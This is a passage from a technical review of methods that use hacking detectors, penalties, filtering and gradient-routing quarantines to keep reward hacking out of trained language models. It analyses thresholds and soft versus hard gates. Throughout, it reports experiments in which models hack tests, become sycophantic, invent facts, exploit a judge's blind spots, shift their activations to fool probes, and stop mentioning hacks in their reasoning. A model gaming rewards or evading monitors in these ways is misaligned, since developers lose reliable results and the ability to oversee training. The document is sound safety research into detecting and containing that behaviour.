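A model that already cheats in one rewarding way has little to gain from discovering another, and this pre-empted exploration reduces the number of missed hacks. Reinforcement learning strengthens a behaviour only to the extent that it earns more than the model's average attempt. In the illustrative calculation, the average reward starts at 0.62, and an invisible hack earns 0.38 more. After training without an intervention, visible hacks have raised the average to 0.89, which shrinks the invisible hack's lead to 0.11. Under the penalty, the average is only 0.69 and the lead is still 0.31.

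This explanation fits the number puzzle, where hacks in the detector's blind spots stayed rare. But it can't explain the supervised coding experiment, because the data were fixed. It also can't explain the toy environments where the model with its quarantine attached kept producing undetected hacks throughout training.

Inoculation depends on how likely an undetected hack already is because of the quarantine. For a simple choice between hacking and not hacking, training on a single hack pushes the model toward hacking in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability of hacking. Raising p from 10% to 90% reduces that push by a factor of nine.

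In reinforcement learning, however, a higher p also makes the hack more frequent. The expected push per attempt is proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 50% and small when hacks are very rare or nearly universal. A quarantine that raises an invisible hack from 0.5% to 8% of attempts would increase the total push towards it about fifteenfold, although each hack would contribute slightly less. This calculation is illustrative and ignores absorption, but it suggests that pre-empting a hack is safer than inoculating against it, unless the quarantine makes the hack almost certain.

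Inoculation and absorption both work only if what the quarantine learns generalises to hacks the detector never flagged. If it doesn't, λm for the blind spot approaches 1 and GRAFT can fail to remove the hacking.

### Penalties and filtering with realistic detectors

The detectors in GRAFT's reinforcement-learning experiments were simple rules with deliberate blind spots. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested more realistic detectors in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, but used them for penalties and filtering, not for a quarantine. In their main environment, Qwen3-4B solves programming problems and can earn full reward by defining its own version of the function that runs the tests. They repeated each setting ten times, and every run without an intervention ended in hacking.

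Wong and colleagues used two kinds of detector. One was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The other was a judge, a separate language model that scores each response for signs of hacking. When they applied a penalty equal to the reward for a correct solution, most runs with either detector still ended in hacking.

For comparison, simulated detectors flipped some of the true labels at random, which leaves no pattern for the model to exploit. Those with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or outperformed realistic detectors of equal or higher accuracy, both at suppressing hacking and at preserving performance.

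The rewards help to explain how much of this is due to the pattern of errors. An undetected hack earns 3.5 and a detected one earns 0.5. With random errors and 90% accuracy, hacking therefore earns 0.8 on average, while Wong and colleagues estimate that an honest attempt earns about 1.25 after allowing for failed solutions and false alarms. Extending their arithmetic to 70% accuracy gives about 1.4 for a hack and 0.65 for an honest attempt, so training should favour hacking. Before training, the judge caught a similar share of hacks (67%) but had a false-alarm rate of only 3.5%, which would make hacking and honest work about equally rewarding. Based on average rewards alone, the judge should have deterred hacking better than the simulated detector with 70% accuracy. It did no better, which suggests that the model exploited the judge's systematic errors.

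The hacks changed in ways that support this. In runs with the judge, 29% of hacks had a block of explanation after the code and 21% printed labelled test cases, compared with 5% for each in runs without a detector. The judge was slightly more likely to miss hacks with either feature, although each correlation was very weak.

The model first exploited mistakes that the probe already made. Later, after hacking had become common, the model's activations shifted so that the probe gave lower scores to the same text. This shift is more worrying for a developer because it could also interfere with other tools that read the model's activations.

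A judge's accuracy before training poorly predicted how much of it the judge would keep during training. Two of the judges, Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1, had almost the same accuracy on a fixed set of examples (86% and 85%) and the same sensitivity (67%). During training, GLM 5.1 lost less accuracy, and the models trained with it solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B. A developer could therefore measure s carefully before training and still have little idea what it would be a few hundred steps later.

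Wong and colleagues also tried filtering, which they call screening. Filtering with the probe prevented the shift in activations, but the model still learned to hack in ways that the probe had missed from the start. Filtering with the judge didn't help. One reason may be that filtering only withholds encouragement for hacking, without giving the model any signal against it.

Filtering with perfect labels still let hacking break out in four of ten runs. A response counted as a hack only if it passed the model's own version of the tests without really solving the problem. Responses that replaced the tests and also solved the problem, or replaced the tests and failed anyway, therefore stayed in training and made replacing the tests more common.

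The formula for R holds only if clean episodes teach no misbehaviour, and these near-misses do teach some. If they make up a share a of all episodes and each teaches the deployed weights μ units, they add aμ to the exposure, and better detection of hacks as defined would not reduce that amount. A quarantine with the same labels would also let near-misses update the deployed weights. The quarantine might absorb some of what they teach, but nobody has tested this.

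### Where penalties worked

Several experiments found that a penalty can suppress hacking well, so a blind spot doesn't always make it ineffective. Khalifa and colleagues applied penalties in the number puzzle using the true hacking status, which removes blind spots. Qwen2.5-7B then cheated on fewer than 20% of problems, compared with 96% without an intervention. Larger penalties worked better than smaller ones, and honest performance kept improving. Removing every hack from the supervised data beforehand worked even better, keeping hacking near zero throughout.

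Imperfect detectors have worked too. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026), an earlier workshop paper on the same kind of environment, found that its best interventions matched the performance of training without the loophole and did not significantly increase hacking. In their larger set of experiments, Wong and colleagues found more failures, but also ways to avoid some of them. Their improved designs used more sensitive detectors and easier problems, along with either a more capable judge or, when the detector was a probe, filtering instead of a penalty.

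They also tested these designs in two other environments. In one, the model answers medical questions and earns partial credit for agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. The improved judge and probe each reduced this sycophancy by more than 22 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the flawed reward, and performance hardly changed. In the other, the model writes biographies and earns extra reward for detail, which encourages it to invent facts. The original judge had no effect on this, while the improved one lowered the hacking rate by 86 points.

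The improved probe lowered it by only 9 points. The probe detected 68% of the hacks in examples collected beforehand, but only about 30% of those that emerged in training. With the same number of hacks, this drop would more than double the number missed, from 32% to about 70% of the total.

Training on easier problems helps because honest work then competes better with hacking, and a developer can do this without knowing what the detector misses. In the coding environment, hacking broke out in all ten unmonitored runs on the hard problems but in only six of ten on the easy ones. In the illustrative calculation, raising the reward for honest work from 0.6 to 0.8 lowers the invisible hack's final share under the penalty from 22% to under 4%.

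How training uses the detector also matters. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) compared detectors that changed the reward with detectors that added a penalty directly to the loss. Changing the reward kept hacking near zero in all three runs with each of two detectors. Three of the four direct penalties eventually failed in every run, and the fourth failed in one of three. By the end, none of the detectors used for direct penalties could recognise a supplied set of hacks at its original threshold, even in runs where hacking stayed low. With a direct penalty, backpropagation computes how to change each weight to lower the detector's score, whereas a changed reward only makes some attempts more or less likely.

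Training pressure on a model's written reasoning can also change what the model reveals about its behaviour. In a small run with such pressure, the share of reward hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026).

A developer can use both a penalty and a quarantine. Ward and colleagues suggest using some detectors to adjust the reward and others to control the gate. This would work best if the detectors had different blind spots, which may be hard to arrange. In three runs where Wong and colleagues trained a model against one judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges not used in the training fell by 30% to 34% on the same responses. A penalty based on one judge could therefore teach the model hacks that the judge controlling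 the gate would also miss.

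## What do false alarms cost, and where should the threshold sit?

A false alarm may make the deployed model less capable, because the developer deletes whatever the model learned from the quarantined episode, but it doesn't make the model misbehave more. A developer can avoid most false alarms by flagging only the most suspicious episodes, though the detector will then miss more of the bad ones. The best threshold depends on how much the deployed model learns from a missed episode, so a threshold that suits filtering may be much too low for a quarantine.

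### What the deployed model loses

Let V be the value of what the model can learn from one clean episode. Some of V can be lost even when the episode isn't flagged, because an unflagged episode updates both parts of the model and the developer deletes one of them. A false alarm therefore loses only an additional κV, where κ is the share of V lost when the gate quarantines the episode minus the share lost when it doesn't. If the deployed weights learn everything from an unflagged episode and nothing from a flagged one, κ is 1. If the unflagged episode instead loses 10% of its value, κ is 0.9.

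Ward and colleagues found signs of losses from unflagged episodes when they tested their number-puzzle model on programming problems. In four unfamiliar prompt formats, deleting the quarantine lowered task performance by 3 to 7 percentage points. The detector in that experiment flagged only real hacks, so false alarms can't explain the drop. The Wikipedia model of Shilov and colleagues also lost knowledge of neighbouring subjects when its quarantine was deleted. This is probably another example, since none of the articles on those subjects carried the biology label.

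V also depends on which clean episodes the detector flags, even if the number of false alarms stays the same. If the detector flags a random 2% of clean episodes, the deployed model loses about 2% of the examples of each skill and probably very little of the skill itself. If it flags every honest attempt that edits a test file, the deployed model may never learn to repair a broken test.

False alarms train features of honest work into the quarantine, which may then also absorb some of the learning from unflagged honest episodes. The reasoning is the same as for the absorption of missed hacks, but nobody has measured this effect separately.

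With a reward penalty, a false alarm directly discourages honest work. Wong and colleagues simulated a 90%-accurate detector, which penalised 10% of correct solutions. A quarantine avoids this particular harm because it does not change the reward.

### Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

Many detectors produce a score, and the developer chooses a threshold to turn it into a verdict. Suppose the score p is the probability that an episode is bad, and the gate quarantines every episode whose score exceeds the threshold. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but also the false-alarm rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate for every threshold. Changing the threshold selects a different point on the same curve, so getting a higher curve requires a better detector.

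Researchers often choose the threshold by convention. Wong and colleagues set theirs so that 5% of the clean validation examples raised a false alarm. Another common choice is the threshold with the highest F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity. Neither rule accounts for how much harm a miss or a false alarm does.

### Deriving the best threshold

Let H be the harm done when the deployed weights fully learn one bad episode. The harm from each decision depends on whether the episode is really bad.

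| | Quarantine the episode | Leave it unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Clean episode | κV | 0 |
| Bad episode | λcH | λmH |

The table leaves out the value that a clean episode loses either way, since it doesn't affect the choice. For an episode with score p, quarantining has the lower expected cost when

(1 − p)κV < p(λm − λc)H

The two sides are equal at the best threshold:

p* = κV / [κV + (λm − λc)H]

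This is a standard way to weigh false alarms against missed episodes, but its application to the quarantine is not a published result. It assumes that missed episodes pass more misbehaviour to the deployed model than caught ones do. If they don't, quarantining an episode has no benefit, whatever score the detector gives it.

Suppose one fully learned bad episode does as much harm as losing 20 clean ones (H = 20V), a quarantined clean episode loses all its value (κ = 1), and caught episodes don't leak (λc = 0). For filtering, λm is 1 and the best threshold is 1/21, or about 5%, so the developer should discard an episode even if it is 90% likely to be clean. For a quarantine with a λm of 0.02, the best threshold is 1/1.4, or about 71%.

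A catch prevents much less harm when the quarantine would have absorbed most of the episode anyway. Each extra catch is worth up to 20 false alarms with filtering, but only 0.4 with this quarantine. With the quarantine, the developer should therefore lower the threshold only if that adds at least five catches for every two false alarms.

The next table applies these costs to an illustrative detector at three thresholds. The run again has 100,000 episodes, 5% of them bad, and costs are in units of V.

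| Threshold | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | False alarms | Misses | Cost with filtering | Cost with quarantine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 0.1% | 95 | 2,500 | 50,095 | 1,095 |
| Medium | 80% | 2% | 1,900 | 1,000 | 21,900 | 2,300 |
| Low | 95% | 10% | 9,500 | 250 | 14,500 | 9,600 |

With the same detector, filtering works best at the low threshold and the quarantine works best at the high one. When absorption is strong, a precise detector is therefore better than a sensitive one.

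The last column doesn't include the value lost from unflagged clean episodes, which can be the largest loss. If each loses 5% of its value, the quarantine's total at the high threshold rises from 1,095 to about 5,840, still well below filtering's lowest total of 14,500. But if only 0.5% of episodes are bad, the quarantine's lowest total is about 5,170, while filtering's total at the medium threshold is 3,990. When misbehaviour is rare, filtering can be the better choice even if absorption is strong, because the quarantine slightly reduces the value of every clean episode to protect against very few bad ones.

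H and V are hard to measure, and neither is constant. If misbehaviour saturates early, the first few leaked episodes do much more harm than later ones. V is probably small when the training data contain thousands of similar clean episodes, and large when they contain only a few.

### A threshold can be too high for absorption

λm can't stay at 0.02 with the detector switched off, because nothing would make a quarantine specialise in misbehaviour if it never received a flagged episode. When Ward and colleagues trained a quarantine without the detector in the number puzzle, deleting the quarantine left much of the hacking in place. Holding λm at 0.02 would wrongly imply that the developer could save money by switching the detector off. All 5,000 bad episodes would then be misses, at a cost of 2,000, which is less than the quarantine's cost at the medium threshold.

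The threshold formula therefore has to allow for λm falling as sensitivity rises, because each extra catch also helps the quarantine absorb the remaining misses. If r is the rate of that fall and λc is constant, the best threshold becomes

p* = κV / {κV + [λm − λc + (1 − s)r]H}

Suppose λm falls steadily from 0.05 at 50% sensitivity to 0.02 at 80%, so r is 0.1. At 80% sensitivity, the best threshold then drops from 71% to 56%. In the table, the quarantine's cost at the high threshold would rise to 2,595, so the medium threshold would be better. The high threshold is better only if its λm is below about 0.044.

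The bilingual and supervised coding experiments suggest that a quarantine can work even when the detector's sensitivity is quite low. In the coding experiment, Ward and colleagues labelled only a fifth of the hacks to imitate a detector whose flags are reliable but which misses many hacks, for example because humans have to check the labels.

However, those experiments hid labels at random, whereas a detector with a high threshold catches the blatant hacks and misses the subtle ones. The quarantine then trains on examples that may not resemble the misses. If they don't, raising the threshold would increase the leak rate by more than the random-label experiments suggest, and the best threshold would be lower.

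### What happened when researchers varied both errors

In the bilingual experiment, Shilov and colleagues varied both the share of missed examples and the false-alarm rate across their full ranges, although an online discussion of gradient routing has assumed that earlier work varied only the first. For each combination, they flagged a chosen share of the Spanish stories and a chosen share of the English ones. Each model made one pass through its data, so a filter with more false alarms also meant less training.

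When the detector missed some of the Spanish, the quarantine usually kept out more of it than filtering did. Filtering matched the quarantine only when the detector caught all the Spanish. Roland and colleagues similarly found that GRAM performed close to filtering across model sizes, except when labels were missing, where GRAM did better.

On English, the quarantine usually did worse than filtering. The gap was largest when the detector had high sensitivity and few false alarms, and it shrank as the detector got worse. A developer with a good detector therefore has less reason to use a quarantine, because filtering removes nearly as much misbehaviour and preserves more general performance.

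Shilov and colleagues point out that a developer could draw any detector's ROC curve, where each point is a threshold, on their maps of the results. This helps compare the two methods for that detector, but it can't identify the best threshold for either one, because the maps show only the difference between the methods and not how much English each lost to false alarms.

The false alarms were also unusually mild. They fell on English stories at random, and 10% of the English was always in a group that the researchers knew to be clean, so even a detector that flagged every English story would have left the model some English to learn from. Real false alarms tend to fall on clean episodes that look bad, and may remove nearly all the examples of a particular skill.

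### What a low threshold does to a filter

For filtering, the formula favours a low threshold, and experiments give some support for this. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medical knowledge from models while preserving related subjects such as biology. They first added random errors to the labels and found that even a small increase in the error rate made a good filter much less effective. They then varied the threshold so that the filter removed between 3% and 50% of the training text. If the models were large enough, lower thresholds gave a better balance between removing medicine and keeping other knowledge, but they also worsened performance on everything else. Rathi and Radford conclude that a weak detector can still make a good filter if the developer sets a very low threshold and can train a larger model.

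They also found a way to reduce the harm from false alarms. A document filter may throw away a long article because of one medical paragraph. Their filter could remove individual tokens, so the model still learned from the rest of the article. At every level of medical knowledge, token filtering did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology than document filtering. The token classifier had the lower F1 score, 0.894 against 0.941, although these scores measure different tasks. The same idea could reduce V in a quarantine, wherever the detector can locate the misbehaviour within an episode.

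The hazardous-biology detector mentioned earlier, with 98% sensitivity and 44% precision, illustrates how a very sensitive filter can produce many false alarms. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used it in *Deep Ignorance* to keep knowledge relevant to biological weapons out of models with 6.9 billion parameters. It flags any document that contains at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms. They deliberately chose to remove too much rather than too little.

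The 44% precision comes from a test set in which about 36% of the documents were bad. The published figures imply that the list flagged about 69% of the clean documents. But a third of the clean documents were web pages the researchers had selected because the list flagged them, so they were certain to be false alarms. Without those pages, precision was 58%. In the real pretraining data, the list flagged only 8.42% of documents, so its false-alarm rate there can't have been much above 9%.

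Precision in the real data was probably much lower than 44%, because hazardous documents are rarer there. O'Brien and colleagues also trained a classifier to review the flagged documents. With a threshold of 0.5, the two stages together removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents, about a ninth of what the list removed alone. If the classifier was roughly right, about eight in nine of the list's flags were false alarms, or around 30 million of the 410 million documents.

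Even so, general performance hardly changed.

| Filter | Hazardous biology questions | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| Keyword list alone | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| Keyword list, then classifier | 30.5% | 57.4% |

The figures are average accuracies. All the models trained on the same amount of text, with the filtered ones repeating some of theirs to replace what was removed. With so much text available, losing any one clean document probably did very little harm. But the general benchmarks mostly test other subjects, so they would miss much of the damage to the models' knowledge of legitimate biology, where false alarms were most likely.

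For the classifier in the last row, O'Brien and colleagues used a threshold of 0.0105. If the scores were true probabilities, this would be the best threshold for a filter when missing one bad document does as much harm as losing about 94 clean ones, though they didn't derive it by weighing those harms. With the same ratio of harm to value and an illustrative λm of 0.02, the best threshold for a quarantine would be about 0.35. The scores may not be true probabilities, because a third of the classifier's training examples were bad. Such a classifier will tend to overstate the risk in data where bad documents are rarer, so a developer needs to recalibrate its scores before applying the formula.

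### Why low false-alarm rates matter most

The formula can also identify the best point on the ROC curve, which is where the slope equals

(1 − b)κV / [b(λm − λc)H]

The slope is how many percentage points of sensitivity the developer gains by accepting one more percentage point of false alarms. With a 5% base rate and the earlier illustrative costs, the best slope is about 1 for filtering and 47.5 for the quarantine. Sensitivity can't exceed 100%, so on a typical ROC curve, which flattens from left to right, the quarantine's false-alarm rate should be at most about 2%. At a base rate of 0.5%, the limit falls to 0.2%. These limits assume that λm is constant, and they are looser if extra catches improve absorption.

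A conventional false-alarm rate of 5% would be far too high here. With a 0.5% base rate, it would produce 4,975 false alarms in the illustrative run, which has only 500 bad episodes.

The area under the whole ROC curve, a common summary of a detector, is a poor guide to how it performs at low false-alarm rates. Suppose two detectors both have an area of 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One recognises 40% of bad episodes with complete confidence and guesses about the rest. The other has a smooth curve on which sensitivity equals the false-alarm rate raised to the power 3/7. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the first catches 40% of bad episodes and the second about 5%. The first is much better for a quarantine, provided that the episodes it misses are similar enough to those it catches.

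Developers would learn more from a detector's sensitivity at false-alarm rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, or from an ROC curve with a logarithmic scale that makes the low rates visible. Measuring such low rates requires many clean episodes. One prompt in Kezendirane's bookkeeping experiment raised no false alarms in 44 clean episodes, which is compatible with a true rate of up to nearly 7%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, a developer would need about 3,000 clean episodes with no false alarms.

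## When is a soft gate better than a hard one?

Most of the gates described so far are hard. Once the detector flags an episode, the gate cancels the episode's whole update to the deployed weights. A soft gate would withhold only a fraction w of that update. At w = 1 the episode updates only the quarantine, at w = 0 the gate treats it as unflagged, and at w = 0.3 the deployed weights receive 70% of their usual update. Putting w in place of the yes-or-no flag d in GRAFT's rules gives one way to do this:

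change in deployed weights ∝ −Σ (1 − w) g

change in quarantine ∝ −Σ (1 + w) h

If a detector is 60% sure that an episode is bad, a soft gate might quarantine 60% of it, while a hard gate quarantines all or none of it, depending on a threshold. The hard gate is usually better because it can isolate more misbehaviour for the same loss of good training. No published experiment appears to compare the two using the same detector, so this conclusion is based on arithmetic and on experiments with related designs.

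### Why a threshold wins when costs are linear

Suppose that withholding half of an update has half the effect of withholding all of it. For a single episode this is reasonable, since each update moves the weights only slightly. With the costs used for setting the threshold, an episode that has probability p of being bad has an expected cost of

C(w) = (1 − p)wκV + p[(1 − w)λm + wλc]H

Here κV is the loss from a false alarm and H is the harm from fully learning one bad episode. The loss is linear in w, so it is lowest at one end of w's range. If p is above the best threshold p*, the line slopes down and the gate should quarantine everything; if p is below p*, it should quarantine nothing. At p*, every w gives the same loss.

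A threshold is also best if the developer fixes in advance how much clean training to give up. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the most sensitive test with a given false-alarm rate flags the cases whose evidence most favours "bad" over "clean".

Suppose a gate quarantines part of a low-scoring episode but leaves part of a high-scoring one alone. Quarantining isolates p / (1 − p) units of bad learning for each unit of clean learning lost, and this ratio is higher for the high-scoring episode. Moving some of the quarantine from the low-scoring episode to the high-scoring one therefore isolates more misbehaviour for the same clean loss. Such swaps remain possible until the gate quarantines everything above a threshold and nothing below it. Quarantine can then be partial only for episodes exactly at the threshold.

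For example, 1,000 episodes with p = 0.8 and 10,000 with p = 0.1 include 1,800 bad episodes and 9,200 clean ones.

| Gate | Bad episodes isolated | Clean episodes lost |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, w = p | 740 | 1,060 |
| Threshold with the same clean loss | 896 | 1,060 |
| Threshold at 0.5 | 800 | 200 |

The setting in the middle row quarantines all the high-scoring episodes and about 956 of the low-scoring ones. The threshold at 0.5 beats the soft gate on both counts because the soft gate takes a tenth of the update from every low-scoring episode. There are many such episodes, so they account for 900 of the 1,060 clean episodes that the soft gate loses.

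With the earlier illustrative values (H = 20V, κ = 1 and no leak from caught episodes), setting w = p in a quarantine with λm = 0.02 gives a loss of 1,484V, compared with 600V for the best threshold. For filtering, where a soft gate would mean giving suspicious episodes less weight, w = p gives a loss of 22,260V, compared with 9,200V for the best threshold. The best threshold is very different in the two cases, but the loss from w = p is more than twice as large in both.

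### When a partial quarantine costs less

Softness can win if half-measures do less than half the damage. Suppose that the costs grow with the square of the fraction:

p(1 − w)²H + (1 − p)w²V

Here H is the harm when the gate leaves a bad episode alone, so it already includes the leak rate, and a quarantined clean episode loses its full value V. Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = pH / [pH + (1 − p)V]

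If H = V, the best fraction is p. The next table gives the losses for the same illustrative episodes in that case, in units of V.

| How costs grow | Soft, w = p | Threshold at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the fraction | 2,120 | 1,200 |
| With its square | 1,060 | 1,200 |

Squaring the losses doesn't change the hard gate's, because they are all 0 or 1. Even then, the soft gate's expected loss is only 12% lower than the hard gate's. It would be 50% lower for episodes with p = 0.5, but only 10% lower for those with p = 0.1 or 0.9.

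It is hard to see why one small update would carry a squared penalty, but a group of similar episodes can have a similar effect, because the first few examples of a skill usually teach more than later ones. Suppose the detector gives 1,000 attempts to edit a test file the same score of 0.75, and 250 of them are honest repairs. A threshold at 0.71 would quarantine all 1,000, and the deployed model might never learn to repair a test. If the skill learned from n clean examples is n / (n + 25), then a soft gate that lets through 20% of each update preserves 73% of what the model would have learned without a gate.

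The same soft gate lets through a fifth of the 750 bad attempts. Under filtering, if misbehaviour saturates at the same rate as the skill, that fifth would produce 89% of the misbehaviour that all 750 would. With a quarantine at λm = 0.02, the gate reduces exposure from the equivalent of 15 ordinary bad episodes to 3, and misbehaviour falls by 71%. A soft gate therefore suits an absorbing quarantine better than a filter, because absorption makes exposure low enough that reducing it further still makes a meaningful difference to misbehaviour.

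A hard gate can do nearly the same thing as a soft one by making random exceptions. Letting through every update from a random fifth of the attempts has about the same average effect as letting through a fifth of every update, but is a bit noisier.

A hard gate is also simpler to build. In GRAFT, Ward and colleagues compare each attempt's reward with the average for unflagged attempts. A soft gate would need a weighted average instead, Σ(1 − w)r / Σ(1 − w), where r is the reward. It would also need GRAFT's correction to the Adam optimiser, because Adam could otherwise undo much of the gate's effect.

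A soft gate also changes what the quarantine learns. With w = p in the example of 11,000 episodes, 41% of the quarantine's extra training comes from bad episodes, compared with 80% for the threshold at 0.5. This could make the quarantine worse at specialising in misbehaviour. But the soft gate also gives it some extra training on subtle hacks, which a high threshold leaves out. These may look more like the hacks the detector misses. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

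### Mixed episodes, poor calibration and uncertain costs

Some episodes are only partly bad. In Ward and colleagues' coding experiment, a training example could run to 16,384 tokens, and one that long might contain a lot of legitimate debugging and a single edit to the tests. If a share m of the episode is bad, m replaces p in the linear loss, and the best gate for the whole episode is still a threshold.

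Splitting the episode would help more. The training loss is a sum over tokens, so a gate could in principle quarantine the tokens that edit the tests and let the rest update the whole model, much as a token filter spares the rest of a document. GRAFT instead masks every token of a flagged attempt. Splitting is also risky in reinforcement learning, because the reward belongs to the whole attempt and a step that looks harmless may have set up the hack.

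Poor calibration generally favours a hard gate. Suppose a third of a detector's training examples were bad, and the developer uses it on data where only 5% are. If nothing else differs, a score of 0.5 now means a probability of about 9.5%. A gate that sets w equal to the score would withhold half the update from each episode with that score, although more than nine in ten of these episodes are clean. With a hard gate, the developer only has to raise the threshold from 0.71 to about 0.96, as long as the detector ranks episodes in the right order.

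Uncertainty about the losses isn't by itself a reason to use a soft gate either. Suppose an episode under filtering has p = 0.1, and H is equally likely to be V or 20V. The expected loss is 0.9V from removing the episode and 1.05V from keeping it, so the developer should remove it entirely.

A developer who wants to limit the worst mistake might still hedge. Removing the whole episode makes the loss 0.8V larger than necessary if H is V, and keeping it makes the loss 1.1V larger than necessary if H is 20V. With w = 0.58, the excess is about 0.46V in either case. The developer accepts a slightly worse average in exchange for this smaller maximum regret.

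How much any of this matters depends on how many episodes score close to the threshold. *Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) analyses models in which a learned router sends each input to specialised sub-networks. For a fixed router and sub-networks, the gap between soft and hard routing depends on how many inputs lie near a boundary between them. That router has no detector or quarantine, but the geometry is similar. Suppose a soft gate rises smoothly around a threshold of 0.5:

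w = 1 / (1 + exp[−(p − 0.5) / 0.05])

This soft gate would quarantine 99.8% of an update at p = 0.8 and 0.03% at p = 0.1, so it would act almost exactly like a hard gate on the illustrative episodes.

### A middle group for doubtful episodes

SGTM, the method from Shilov and colleagues, handles doubtful data differently, by putting them in a middle group that updates all the weights. Of the other two groups, one trains only the quarantine, and the other trains only the deployed weights, with the quarantine off.

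Doubtful episodes have w = 0 because the deployed weights receive the full update. The middle group adds a choice about whether to switch the quarantine on. Doing so may let the quarantine absorb hidden misbehaviour, but it may also absorb some of what the model learns from clean episodes.

A calculation that does not appear in Shilov and colleagues' work suggests how wide the middle group should be. Let ε be the share of V that a clean episode loses when it trains both parts. If bad episodes leak at full strength with the quarantine off and caught ones don't leak at all, the doubtful group should include every score between

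p_low = εV / [εV + (1 − λm)H]

p_high = (1 − ε)V / [(1 − ε)V + λmH]

With H = 20V, λm = 0.02 and an illustrative ε of 5%, the gate should treat an episode as clean only if the probability that it is bad is below 0.25%, and as bad only if that probability is above 70%.

Suppose the illustrative 11,000 episodes belong to a run of 100,000, and each of the other 89,000 has a 0.1% chance of being bad. Training on those 89,000 costs 1,780V with the quarantine off and 4,481V with it on. But with it off, the 89 bad episodes among them leak at full strength, which raises the run's exposure from about 22 ordinary bad episodes to 109. A developer who cares mainly about residual misbehaviour may want to keep more data in the doubtful group than the cost rule recommends.

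There is a limit to how much clean data can train with the quarantine on. In an experiment with children's stories, Roland and colleagues varied the probability that a batch of general text trains with a randomly chosen module switched on. At zero, the model's compute ratio on general text was 0.98 without modules but only 0.87 with one attached. For probabilities between 0.4 and 0.8, both ratios were about 0.93. When a module was on for every general batch, the ratio without modules fell to 0.79, because the shared network had come to depend on them. Knowledge of the restricted subjects after deletion fell only slightly over the whole range, from 0.77 to 0.71. So ε isn't really constant, and it can rise steeply if too little training happens with the quarantine off.

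Shilov and colleagues didn't test which limits are best, because they didn't choose the doubtful group by how doubtful each case was. They put a random 75% of the English stories into it in the bilingual experiment, and a random 90% of the non-biology articles in the Wikipedia one. Using a detector's actual scores might work better, by keeping the most suspicious of those articles out of the clean group, or worse, if the detector is confidently wrong about some of them.

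### Leaving the seal partly open

A developer can also loosen the gate for data that is certainly restricted. In GRAM, Roland and colleagues' design, each labelled batch updates its own module and, with a chosen probability, the shared weights too. Each decision is all-or-nothing, so GRAM is a hard gate with random exceptions. The table gives compute ratios at the two extremes, from the same kind of experiment on stories. The last column is for models that Roland and colleagues retrained briefly on restricted stories after deleting the module.

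| Probability | General text | Restricted, module attached | Restricted, module deleted | Restricted, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

Opening the gate completely improved general performance by 0.07 but raised the restricted knowledge left after deletion by 0.20. After retraining, that model was nearly as good on restricted stories as one that had trained on them normally. Roland and colleagues recommend probabilities between 0.3 and 0.5. In their main stories experiment, which used 0.3, GRAM's ratio after retraining was 0.86, compared with 0.87 for filtering. With a moderately loose gate, restricted knowledge was therefore about as hard to restore as if the model had never trained on the restricted data.

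One reason for the soft gate in this experiment is that restricted stories are still ordinary English and teach the shared network things that are useful elsewhere. Another is that developers of access-controlled models also want a capable version for trusted users. Doubt about the labels can't justify the soft gate here, because every label was correct. With reward hacking, much of the case for a soft gate disappears, because nobody is likely to want the version that cheats.

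Shilov and colleagues' looser seal for biology greatly improved the version for trusted users. With the quarantine attached, an ordinary model could match the tightly sealed model's biology using 85% less computation, and the loosely sealed model's using 30% less. After deletion, the savings were 99% for the tight seal and 88% for the loose one. The smaller saving reflects the leak described earlier, which left the loosely sealed public version worse than filtering. The loose version's quarantine was also four times as large, which may explain part of the trusted version's improvement.

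A soft gate has little advantage for a developer who will release only the version without the quarantine. Shilov and colleagues tested two other variants that kept the quarantine at its original size but let biology articles update some of the shared weights. Both performed better than standard SGTM on general topics and on subjects close to biology. But at any given level of performance on those topics, they removed less biology knowledge than standard SGTM or either filter.

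Developers can also set intermediate levels of access after training, without letting restricted data train the shared weights. Roland and colleagues gradually increased a module's contribution from zero to full strength, and the restricted knowledge returned while general performance stayed the same.

### Isolation without a gate on each episode

The LessWrong experiment that uses the starting values of two add-on modules to separate cheating from honest work began as an attempt to build a gate without labelled episodes. The experimenter took about 20 coding problems, each with an honest and a cheating solution, and averaged the difference in the model's internal activity between the two. This average is a steering vector, which should point towards cheating. A gate could then quarantine any attempt whose activity or gradient lies far enough in that direction.

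At first, this cut hacking to zero, from 32% without routing, but a vector made from text about vampires and werewolves did just as well. To save time, the experimenter had inserted ready-made hacks into the training batches, and almost any meaningful direction could separate these from the model's own writing.

Without the inserted hacks, the vectors were poor detectors. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and sensitivity but favours precision, no vector made without true labels scored above 0.45. The vampires-and-werewolves vector scored 0.37, and a direction fitted to the true labels scored 0.69. A soft gate would not have made up for such a poor detector, because it loses a little of what every clean episode teaches unless the detector gives those episodes low scores.

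The experimenter then used the same contrast to set the modules' starting values, with no gate. The trained model's hack rate was 0.529 with the quarantine attached and 0.195 after it was deleted. In the layered calculation used earlier to illustrate absorption, a head start can matter this much. With no detector (s = 0), the two parts keep their starting ratio, so a quarantine that starts three times as strong as the other part ends up with three-quarters of the habit.

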